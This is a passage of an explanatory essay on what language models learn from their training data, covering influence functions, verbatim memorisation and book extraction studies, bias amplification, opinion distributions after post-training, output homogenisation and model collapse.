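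The first factor is the direction of change in the weights $\theta$ that would make the answer more probable. The last is the direction in which a little more training on the document would push the weights. The influence is positive if the two roughly agree. The matrix $H^{-1}$ accounts for the rest of the data, which constrain some weights more than others. Researchers can only approximate this matrix for a large model, so the results are estimates.

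In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. For small models, the most influential documents tended to share words with the output. For larger models, they more often expressed the same idea in different words. But if a document contained the two key phrases of a fact in the opposite order to the question and answer, its influence dropped almost to zero. A person who learns that the first president of the United States was George Washington has also learned who George Washington was, but these models seem to have learned the fact largely in one direction, as we would expect if they had learned a surface pattern.

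In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer from two models made by the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 37% and zero.

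The documents that influenced the mathematical answers tended to show how to do that kind of problem, often as a formula or code. A document that helped with one slope question generally helped with other slope questions, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions had no such documents in common. The larger model also depended less on any single document when solving a problem than when recalling a fact.

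One model can therefore draw on stored items for one question and on a method for the next, so probably no single description fits its behaviour. The 5 million documents were a small part of the pretraining data, and an answer to one of the slope questions may have appeared in the rest. But that would not easily explain why the sample contained so many of the factual answers and so few of the mathematical ones. The mathematics was easy, and the models learned the methods from people who had written them down, so the results support the claim that models can learn a procedure from examples but are not evidence about whether they can discover one.

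### An experiment that would decide more

The interventions on beakers and on the Dallas question, together with the translations into digits, rule out the strong parrot claim unless "surface statistics" includes relations that counting neighbouring words would not reveal. They don't affect the modest claim, because none of them tested for an intention to communicate, and the octopus could have kept an equally good record of the islanders' coconuts without such an intention.

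Researchers still disagree about whether models learn general rules or many local shortcuts. Both sides expect good predictions, successful probes and some effect from interventions, so more evidence of these kinds won't settle the question. A better experiment would use a model whose training data are completely known, and would combine an intervention with questions about situations whose rarity in those data has been measured.

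Researchers could, for example, train a model on a large set of generated stories in which people move keys, coins and letters between drawers, pockets and boxes. The stories would leave out certain combinations, such as a key in a box, but would mention both keys and boxes often. The researchers would then find the model's internal record of where the key is and change it from the drawer to the box. They would ask the model where the key is, whether the drawer is empty, whether the box will rattle if shaken, and whether Anna, who has only the box, can unlock the door.

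If the model has a general rule for where things are, all its answers should change to match the new location, and they should be about as accurate for a key in a box as for a coin in a pocket. If it has a collection of shortcuts, some answers should reflect the new location and others the old one, and the errors should occur mostly on combinations missing from the stories. The researchers could repeat the test with and without written intermediate steps. If the steps removed the errors, that would mean the model had already learned the parts of the rule and lacked only a way to combine them in a single pass.

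## How much is stored word for word

A model that has learned general rules can also store particular texts in its weights. Nobody can find those texts by inspecting the weights. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that even the people who build a model usually can't say what it has stored or where. Researchers therefore give a model the beginning of a text and check whether it outputs the rest.

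### Completing a text without having memorised it

In the standard test, a researcher gives the model the first half of a passage from a training document and checks whether greedy decoding produces the second half exactly. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) call this "completion" in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, and use "extraction" only when someone has also confirmed that the text was in the training data. Even then, the model may have predicted the text without memorising it. For example, a model that can count could complete a list of the numbers from 1 to 100.

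To find out how much completion depends on the exact text, Liu and colleagues trained models of several sizes on 33.6 billion tokens. For each model, they listed the 50-token sequences it could complete when given the first half. The list for a model with 1.6 billion weights had about 150,000 sequences. They then deleted every exact occurrence of the listed sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

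Near-duplicates, which differed from the deleted sequences by a few characters and so escaped deletion, explain most of this result. Completions learned from them still count as memorisation in any ordinary sense, because the wording came from the data. When the researchers also removed any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a listed sequence, the new model completed only about 1% of the listed sequences. Many of these were patterns such as counting in Roman numerals, which don't count as memorisation in that sense.

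Liu and colleagues also took a social media post that was almost certainly new to the models and made garbled versions of it, replacing about half of the tokens in each at random. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with half a billion weights could complete the original word for word. A model can therefore learn to reproduce a text that no training document contains intact, and a search of the training data for exact matches would not find that text.

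Longer matches are better evidence of memorisation. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, cite an experiment in which Olmo 2 produced the right next 10 tokens about a quarter as often for texts outside its training data as for texts in it. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.02% for texts outside the training data and 0.74% for texts in it. A second model can also serve as a check, much as in Morris and colleagues' method for counting memorised bits. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) counts a piece of code as memorised only if the model under study nearly reproduces it and a reference model doesn't. By that test, the model had memorised 0.5% of the functions tested from its training data.

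### The probability of an exact continuation

Greedy decoding gives a yes or a no, but most products sample their tokens, so the same opening can lead to different continuations. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore calculate how likely the exact continuation is. They take a window of 100 tokens from a book and split it into an opening of 50 and a continuation of 50. If $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, the probability of the continuation is

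$$p=\prod_{t=51}^{100}p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of the book's next token, given everything before it in the window, when the model samples from its 40 most likely tokens. One pass through the model gives all 50 factors, so the researchers don't have to generate any text. They count the window as extracted if $p$ is at least 0.1%, meaning at least one attempt in a thousand, on average, would produce the exact words.

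One in a thousand sounds like a low bar, but multiplying 50 probabilities makes it a high one.

| Probability of every token | Probability of all 50 | Attempts needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 2 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 87.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 80% | 0.001% | 70,000 |

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 80% is predicting extremely well, but it still falls far short of the threshold, which allows about 0.2 bits per token. Chinchilla averaged more than two bits per token on Wikipedia, and at that rate a particular 50-token continuation has a probability below 1 in $10^{30}$.

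Cooper and colleagues checked the threshold on texts that the models couldn't have memorised. They ran Meta's Llama models on four books published after the models' training cutoff. In one, a novel, no window reached even $10^{-13}$%, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only four short passages passed the threshold, including quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which were very likely in Phi 4's training data from other sources. The threshold could evidently be much lower without letting in chance matches, so the results probably understate memorisation.

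### Some books almost whole, most hardly at all

The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 of them on 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They moved the window forward 10 characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall in at least one continuation whose probability is above the chosen threshold.

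Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, which had memorised George Orwell's *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost completely. At the 0.1% threshold, its coverage of *Harry Potter* was about 96%. The table gives coverage at stricter thresholds, with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, for comparison.

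| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9 | 75.4 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

High coverage across separate windows doesn't guarantee that a model can produce the whole book in one run, because each window starts with 50 tokens of the real text. To test this, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the start of the first sentence of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, using a decoding method that searches for the most probable text. The model produced nearly the whole book, though the researchers had to supply the chapter headings because it tended to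 stop at the end of a chapter. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the result scored 0.992, and most of the differences were in formatting. They call this an extreme case, unlike most of the other books they tested. In a later study, some of the same researchers recovered long passages of some books from several commercial systems.

An average over the whole collection hides these differences between books. For random windows from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B passed the test only about 0.6% of the time. The model could have memorised 0.6% of every book, or about 1,200 whole books and nothing from the rest, so an author can't use the average to work out how much of her own book was memorised. The 200 books can't show how many of the others resemble *Harry Potter*, because Cooper and colleagues chose half of them deliberately, including famous titles and books by authors who had sued Meta.

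Developers often report averages of this sort from their own tests. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a test in which models trained on Portuguese web pages received the first half of a document. In over 99% of cases, the continuation shared no more than six consecutive words with the real one. This is good evidence about typical pages, but weak evidence about unusual ones. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports little overlap on average in a similar test on 965 documents, but a noticeably closer match for an Estonian medical text. That text appeared several times in the training data, as well as in translation.

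The test can also miss memorised text. Text extracted from Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when the openings were 50 tokens long, and nearly 80% when they were 800 tokens long. Requiring exact wording also misses near-verbatim copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports a case where the exact continuation had a probability of zero, but versions within five small edits of it had a combined probability of 86%. So a low score means that a particular method recovered little, and another might recover more.

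### Why models memorise some texts and not others

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models reproduced more training text when the model was larger, the text occurred more often in the data, or the prompt was longer. In each case the relation was log-linear, so each further tenfold increase in that factor added roughly the same amount of reproduced text. A longer prompt only reveals more of what the model has already memorised.

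It is hard to tell why a model has memorised a sentence from ordinary training data, because a sentence that appears on many pages may also be short and simple. To separate these causes, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data, choosing at random whether each would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

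The larger models memorised texts after fewer repetitions. With the same number of repetitions, training on more data weakened memorisation, so memorisation depends on how common a text is relative to the rest of the data. The finished model had not memorised texts that the researchers inserted only in the first quarter of training. Inserting texts only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading the same texts throughout training.

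Wei and colleagues had also expected passages from popular books to be easier to memorise, because people discuss those books online. When passages were repeated equally often, they found no noticeable difference in the smaller Hubble model and only a slight one in the larger. This suggests that models memorise famous books such as *Harry Potter* mainly because the web holds so many copies and excerpts of them. The results for *Beloved* fit this explanation, since the seven largest models Cooper and colleagues tested had all memorised the same much-quoted passages. But the slight difference in the larger Hubble model might grow in a model with 70 billion weights.

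Memorisation depends on more than model size and repetition. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) confirms that memorisation rises with size, but reports that the rate differs a lot between model families. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba covered about 4% and 6%. Much of this difference may come from which data the developers chose and how thoroughly they removed duplicates, but outsiders rarely know enough about either to check.

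Researchers disagree about whether distinctive text is easier to memorise. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) cites several studies in which rare or atypical texts made up a disproportionate share of what language models had memorised. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) instead describes simpler, more predictable text as easier to memorise. Part of this disagreement may come from the tests. A model can complete predictable text without having memorised it, which inflates the count for simple text unless researchers compare the result with a second model. An unusual passage is harder to complete without having memorised it, so a correct continuation is better evidence of memorisation.

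A model can also keep what a text states without keeping its words, which a search for verbatim matches would not detect. Wei and colleagues trained some models on many rewordings of artificial biographies and could still recover personal details from the models. With enough repetition, the larger of these models produced details from a name alone more accurately than one trained on exact copies.

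### Images

Image generators also memorise some of their training data. Lemley and Cooper cite a 2023 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and others extracted training images from Stable Diffusion. They also quote a former head of the company behind it, who said in 2022 that the training had squeezed 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, too little to hold even a thumbnail, so the weights can't contain most of the images. Any image that someone can extract must take up far more space than this average.

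A diffusion model that fitted its training data perfectly would generate only training images, just as a language model that fitted perfectly would repeat any text that occurs once. Developers stop training well before that point, but *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* reports that even a model stopped early already has a systematic bias towards reproducing the most common features of its training images. Such a model could reproduce many of these features without copying any single image, and a search for copied images would not detect this.

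### How much ordinary output matches existing text

Extraction tests measure what a model can reproduce when someone tries to make it. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) instead gave chatbots everyday tasks, such as writing a travel blog, a film review or a tutorial. They searched 10 terabytes of web text for exact matches to strings of at least 50 characters in the output, roughly a line of print. Matching strings made up 7% to 15% of the output, depending on the model.

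People also repeat existing phrases, so Aerni and colleagues ran the same search on stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online. For all three, the typical person's text contained no such string. The average for film reviews was still above 7%, because some reviewers had plagiarised. Of 135 reviews that consisted almost entirely of existing text, 101 were copied from older reviews on the same site and 21 from other sites.

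Many of the models' matches are stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which two writers could easily produce independently. But chance doesn't explain all of the matches, because in the news articles the models wrote, the overlap was almost twice as high for events that their training data covered as for later ones. Overlap with the web also varied by task. It averaged more than 27% for encyclopedia articles, and was at least three times as high for explanatory writing in general as for creative writing.

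Long matches were rare. About 2.5% of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained a match of 1,000. One of the longest was 1,170 characters from a Wikipedia article about black holes. Instructing the models not to reproduce existing text cut the average for the Llama models from about 16% to 6%, but some outputs still contained matches of 600 or 700 characters. The models date from 2024. Their developers don't publish the training data, so the web text was only a substitute for it.

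Barmina and colleagues used three open base models, including Olmo 3, so they could search the real training data. They counted outputs that shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with any training document. The ranges cover four pairings of a model and a body of training text.

| What the model received | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence on a subject close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
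| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The highest figure is for Olmo 3 without a prompt. A base model with nothing to continue starts a new document, and documents often start with boilerplate. The researchers examined 100 matching outputs from Olmo 3 without a prompt, and 72 were code or coding exercises. Other models produced software licences and formulaic notices from old newspapers. These rates may not apply to chatbots, since post-training could raise or lower them.

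Some researchers instead measure n-gram novelty, the share of word sequences of a given length that never occur in the training data. The result depends heavily on the length. Nearly every three-word sequence in a model's or a person's writing has occurred before, while a 50-word sequence is nearly always new unless it was copied. Barmina and colleagues prompted models with everyday sentences from human volunteers, whose longest match with the training data averaged about seven tokens. For the models' continuations of everyday sentences, the longest match averaged 13 to 18 tokens. But the continuations could be much longer than the prompts, which gave them more chances to match, so the gap doesn't show how much more the models repeat than people do.

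### "Stores copies" and "stores only statistics"

A language model's weights can hold a whole book closely enough for someone to get it back. But a model's capacity is too limited to hold everything it trained on, and the results for *Sandman Slim* show that it doesn't. Both sides in copyright suits, as Cooper and colleagues describe them, therefore make claims that are false in general. Authors tend to call language models giant copying machines, and developers answer that a model contains only statistical correlations.

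The developers are right that a model has no separate file for each book and that its weights only determine probabilities, but those probabilities can be lopsided enough to fix a text. Lemley and Cooper compare a memorised passage to a loaded die that lands on three 95% of the time. The result of each roll is still random, but anyone who rolls the die a few times will almost certainly get a three. The weights of Llama 3.1 70B contain similarly lopsided statistics about *Harry Potter*, and a program can reconstruct the novel from them.

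Lemley has represented developers in some of these suits, though his findings with Cooper don't clearly favour either side. They adopt a corrected version of Chiang's comparison of a model to a blurry JPEG, in which the blur is uneven and a few texts stay almost perfectly sharp. Whether a model stores a copy therefore depends on the model and the text.

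## Whether models keep the proportions of their data

A model that repeats little of its training text word for word may still keep the proportions in it. Suppose again that 70 of 100 training sentences beginning "the nurse said that" continue with "she" and 30 with "he", and that a model has learned exactly these probabilities. How often "she" appears in its output then depends on the decoding settings. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities before rescaling them, so the share of "she" becomes

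$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2}=\frac{0.49}{0.58}\approx 0.84$$

| Decoding | "She" (%) | "He" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 60 | 40 |
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 70 | 30 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 77 | 23 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84 | 16 |
| Temperature 0.2 | 99 | 1 |
| Greedy (always the likeliest word) | 100 | 0 |

Nucleus sampling changes the proportions more abruptly. If a model gives one word a probability of 70% and "he" a probability of 30%, a threshold of 0.75 keeps both words in that proportion, but a threshold of 0.7 removes "he" entirely. A model that fits its data perfectly can therefore produce distorted output, and a reader who sees only the output can't tell whether the weights or the sampling settings caused the distortion.

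Proportions can shift at five points. People record some things more than others, developers filter the records, training fits them imperfectly, post-training changes the fitted model, and decoding can change how often each output appears.

### What people recorded and developers kept

Small preferences at the early stages compound quickly. Suppose 60% of the nurses in some set of real events were women, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that writers are 1.2 times as likely to mention a nurse who is a woman as one who is a man, and that the developers' filters keep sentences about women at 1.3 times the rate of sentences about men. The odds then rise to 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.3 = 2.34 before any training, which is about the 70 to 30 split in the example.

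*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) reported that the growth of images online makes gender bias considerably worse. The follow-up, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), examined age, which is easier to check against the facts. The US census shows no systematic difference in age between working women and working men, but in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, women appear younger than men across occupations and social roles. Among celebrities, whose real ages are public, the gap was 6.5 years on the film site IMDb and 3.3 years on Wikipedia. The comparison with real workers is rough because census figures by both age and sex were available only for whole industries. Even so, in production and in services, women were older than men in every census year examined, while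 Google Images showed the men as older.

The researchers then had ChatGPT write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. Applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger than applicants with men's names and had 0.9 fewer years of experience, although the researchers had picked names that suggest similar ages. When ChatGPT scored the résumés, it gave older applicants higher marks, and age helped men more than women.

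Guilbeault and colleagues call this amplification because a widely used product spreads the distortion further. They did not compare the résumés with ChatGPT's own training data, so the model may have exaggerated the age gap in its data, copied it or reduced it. The study shows most clearly that the online record is itself distorted, so even a model that copied it perfectly would misdescribe the workforce.

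Filtering is harder to study from outside, because developers seldom publish what they removed. Lin cites an analysis of AI-generated pictures of the war between Russia and Ukraine. The pictures left out death, injury and the suffering of children and refugees, and showed too many city scenes. The developers may have filtered violent pictures out of the training data, or the product may be set up not to generate them, and the finished pictures would look the same either way.

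### A faithful model that seems biased

Izzo's comparison with training counts showed an imperfect fit, which need not be skewed in any particular direction. Bias amplification is the more specific claim that a model's outputs show an association more strongly than its training data do.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this on Stable Diffusion, whose training pictures and captions were public. For 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures with each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification is

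$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated ones, so their share went from 25 to 40 points below an even split, a difference of 15 points. The average difference over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, which looks like a serious exaggeration.

Most of the model's apparent exaggeration of gender imbalance came from comparing images generated from prompts that didn't state a person's sex with training images whose captions sometimes did. People tend to state a person's sex in a caption when it is unexpected. Captions did so for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male mechanics. Women made up 40% of engineers whose captions stated their sex and 10% of the rest. The share of women among the engineers the model drew matched the share in training images whose captions, like the prompts, didn't state the person's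 sex.

| Training pictures compared | Prompts | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All whose captions name the occupation | Short prompts | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | Short prompts | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | Short prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | Short prompts | 4.35 |
| All whose captions name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |
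| Only captions without gender words | The captions themselves | 2.05 |

The 0.68 figure understates how far the model strays from its data, because many captions say "female" or "male". The model followed such words 98% of the time, so these captions don't test its own associations. The 2.05 figure is a fairer measure when the wording matches. With short prompts, some amplification remained after both restrictions, including 8.7 points for "A portrait photo of", and Seshadri and colleagues could not explain it. They also left out occupations in which the majority switched from one sex to the other, so the averages don't cover every kind of shift.

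However, people who use image generators write short prompts, and they get 10% women, compared with 25% in the training data as a whole. The lower figure is close to the proportion of women in training images with captions like those prompts.

### Opinions after post-training

Opinion polls report what share of people gave each answer, so they can be used to compare whole distributions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from American polls by the Pew Research Center to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability that each model gave to each answer with the answers of the public and of 60 groups within it.

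Their score takes account of the order of the answers. It measures how far probability would have to move along the scale to turn the model's distribution into the human one. If $W$ is that distance and $N$ the number of answers, the score for a question is

$$1-\frac{W}{N-1}$$

If everybody answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always picks "a fair amount" scores 0.67 and one that always picks "not at all" scores 0.

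| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (with post-training) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The base model's answers were closer than the post-trained model's to those of every group in the table. They were also closer to poorer people's answers than to richer people's, while the post-trained model's were closer to those of richer people and liberals. OpenAI had reported that the people who rated answers for its earlier InstructGPT models were mostly young and had degrees, and almost none were over 65. Santurkar and colleagues note the resemblance between these raters and the post-trained model's leanings, but can't confirm the cause because OpenAI doesn't publish who rates answers for its products. Describing a group in the prompt brought most models'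 answers somewhat closer to that group's, but differences between groups remained.

The lower scores after post-training don't necessarily mean that the model contains less information about public opinion, because the score rewards spreading probability across the answers when people disagree. Suppose people split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent over four answers. A model with no information about their opinions that spread its probability evenly would score 0.83, while one that correctly put all its probability on the most popular answer would score 0.67. These figures are close to the real scores, and ada, the smallest of OpenAI's base models, scored highest in the study.

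Overconfidence seems to be the main problem with text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. When the researchers compared its answers with the most common ones in each political group, it matched liberals and moderates well, but its probabilities did not reflect how many people in those groups disagreed.

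No ordinary decoding setting can turn 99 to 1 back into 70 to 30. That would take a temperature of about 5.4, which would make the rest of the text close to random. These models are from 2022 or earlier, so their particular opinions are only of historical interest, but the example shows that post-training can sharpen the learned distribution itself.

A preference for familiar wording among raters would be enough to cause this. In a common form of post-training, the model earns a reward $r(y)$ for an answer $y$ and pays a penalty for moving away from its earlier probabilities $p_0(y)$. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best solution is

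$$p(y)\propto p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters give a bonus of $\alpha\log p_0(y)$ to the more typical one. The solution becomes

$$p(y)\propto p_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

When $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2 and a 70 to 30 split becomes 84 to 16, as it does at a temperature of 0.5. Here the change is in the weights, so even plain sampling gives 84 to 16. Lin lists training pressure towards generic phrasing among the causes of bland output. The calculation shows how such pressure would work, but measuring its strength would require a study of real ratings.

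Post-training can also bring proportions nearer to a human standard. *Bias of AI-generated content* compares the share of male and female words in AI-written news with their share in matching articles from the New York Times and Reuters. The average gap was 15.4 percentage points for ChatGPT and 16.9 for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the paper attributes the difference to ChatGPT's training on human feedback. The evidence is thin because the confidence intervals overlap. The paper also measures the gap article by article, so a model could get the overall proportions right and still score badly if it distributed male and female words differently across articles.

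### Moral values in nineteen countries

Comparing opinions across countries is a broader test than comparing them within one. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave six open-weight models a questionnaire of 36 moral statements, such as "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue". He told each model to answer as someone from one of 19 countries, collected 50 sets of answers per country, and compared them with surveys of people there. He concludes that the models understate moral differences between cultures and represent Western countries better than others.

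His figures are more mixed than that. Three of the six models gave detectably different answers for different countries on at least 32 of the 36 statements, but Mistral 7B did so on only 2. The average gap between models and people was slightly smaller for the five African countries (about 1.42) than for the five European ones (about 1.57). Japan had by far the largest gap (2.97).

A detectable difference between countries isn't necessarily a correct one. If a model gives almost the same answer each time it is asked to answer as a Kenyan, even a tiny shift when it answers as a Belgian will pass a statistical test. A few of the gaps are also puzzling because they are above 4, the largest possible difference between two averages on a five-point scale. The safest reading of Münker is that models vary greatly in how they portray other cultures, and that larger models aren't reliably better. For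 example, Qwen's small model came closer to the human answers than its large one.

### When a system must give one answer

The idea that models amplify bias comes from older systems that label pictures. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) used photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it. Women were the cooks in about two thirds of the cooking pictures used for training, but the system labelled 84% of the cooks in new pictures as women. The majority gender's share grew by an average of 5 percentage points across all the activities. In a second collection, which linked objects such as forks and keyboards to men or women, it grew by 3.6 points. Activities that were already lopsided tended to become more so. For example, men's share of the people tuning something rose from 88% in the training pictures to 100% in the predictions.

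These systems output the label with the highest score, like greedy decoding, which makes sense for a developer who wants accuracy. In the nurse example, always guessing "she" is right 70% of the time, while guessing in proportion is right only 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09). So accuracy conflicts with faithful proportions whenever the evidence is unclear. If the cook's sex were obvious in half of the kitchen photographs, and the system guessed "woman" in all the others, it would report about 83% women. The real system was more complicated, but this hypothetical figure is close to the one observed.

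Zhao and colleagues reduced the amplification without retraining the model. They adjusted its choice of labels across the whole set of new pictures, aiming to keep the ratio of men to women for each activity within 5 points of the training data. This removed about 40% of the amplification for activities and 47% for objects, while accuracy on activities fell only from 24.14% to 24.01%.

### Outputs that resemble each other

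If post-training and decoding favour the likeliest answer, different users should get similar answers. Homogenisation means that outputs are more alike than the human work they accompany or replace. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), which Lin summarises, readers judged individual stories to be more creative when they were written with a model's help, but those stories were also more similar to one another. Both findings can hold because a plot twist that improves each story also makes the stories more alike if the model suggests it to every writer.

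Lin also cites a study of more than 4 million artworks, in which the average novelty of content fell after artists began to use AI, while the most novel work became more novel. An average can therefore hide changes at the extremes.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the broadest claim, that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests and that this threatens human creativity in the long term. In its best-known example, answers to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" supposedly fell into just two clusters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined three of the earlier paper's central results. When they labelled each answer by what it compared time to, the labels contradicted the two-cluster description, as did several other methods of analysis.

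Their other main objection is to the baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* compared the similarity of answers to one prompt with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts. But metaphors about time by a hundred different poets would also resemble each other more than they resembled recipes. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of the measured similarity to the shared topic, though they report that some effect remains. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse, whereas *Artificial Hivemind* had concluded that the remedy must come from training. They leave open whether the hivemind exists. Comparing the models with many people answering the same prompt would help settle that more than another measure of how alike the models are.

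There is reason to expect post-training to narrow the range of a model's outputs somewhat, even when each answer is good. A base model's outputs can vary as much as the people whose writing it learned from, whereas a post-trained model mostly writes as one default character. Its outputs therefore vary roughly as much as one writer's work does from day to day, which is usually less than the variation among a thousand writers.

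### "The average of the internet"

A model that has learned a 70 to 30 split between "she" and "he" produces one word or the other, since the two words have no average. People sometimes say that a chatbot gives the average of the internet, but this doesn't literally describe any of the results above. Greedy decoding gives the most common word, which statisticians call the mode. Over a longer text, the mode can be quite unlike anything typical. If we draw ten of the nurse sentences at random, the single most likely sequence is "she" ten times in a row, but this happens less than 3% of the time, and a typical set has "she" about seven times.

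Lin objects that the phrase confuses the learned distribution with a sample from it. A model learns a different distribution for each context, and these include rare patterns as well as common ones. He says that bland answers usually come from product choices, such as a low temperature, a uniform system prompt, and training that favours generic phrasing, and so are not mathematically inevitable. He advises varying the prompt and the settings before drawing conclusions about the model. The success of prompting in the time-metaphor experiments and the higher share of "he" at a higher temperature both support him.

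The objection applies only partly to text-davinci-003, because its 99% was a probability read directly from the model, without sampling. Post-training had narrowed the distribution, so a user who sampled a thousand answers would have found hardly any dissent. Lin counts post-training among the product choices, and a developer could have trained the model differently, but a user can't undo that choice by changing the sampling settings.

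"Internet" is also misleading, because the training text is filtered and reweighted, so it differs from the web, and raters who resemble only part of the public then reshape the model. For a chatbot with default settings, "the most common answer, as adjusted by its developers" would be more accurate than "average". That phrase would still only describe what the chatbot usually writes, which is a poor guide to what the same model can write when someone asks for something unusual.

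### Training on a model's own output

Model output now appears across the web, so developers may collect it as training data for the next model. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argue that repeating this process leads to model collapse, in which models first lose the rare cases in the original data and eventually lose most of its variety. Chance alone can cause this, even without bias or a low sampling temperature.

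Suppose the 100 original sentences contain "she" 70 times, "he" 29 times and "they" once. A model learns these proportions exactly and writes 100 new sentences by plain sampling. The probability that none of them contains "they" is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

If the new sentences don't include "they" and developers train the next model on those sentences alone, that model gives "they" a probability of zero, and no later model can recover the word. The chance of losing "he" in the same step is about one in a thousand trillion. After ten rounds, "they" has disappeared in more than 80% of cases. The shares of the common words also rise and fall from round to round, with no tendency to return to their original values. After ten rounds, the share of "she" is typically about 14 percentage points away from its original 70%.

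Real training sets are far larger, which slows the loss of any one word. But they also contain many more rare items, including many facts and phrases that occur only once, and the same arithmetic applies to these. Real models also smooth over their data, so they may assign some probability to a word they haven't seen, but they also make errors that can carry over to the next model.

The usual reply is that developers don't throw the old data away. If each round adds 100 new sentences to everything collected before, "they" can't vanish, because the original sentence is still there. The drift also stays small. The first batch of new sentences is half of the total, the next is a third, and the one after that a quarter, so each batch can shift the proportions less than the one before. The variance of the total drift, relative to the sampling variance of one batch, is at most

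$$\frac{1}{2^2}+\frac{1}{3^2}+\frac{1}{4^2}+\dots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}-1\approx 0.64$$

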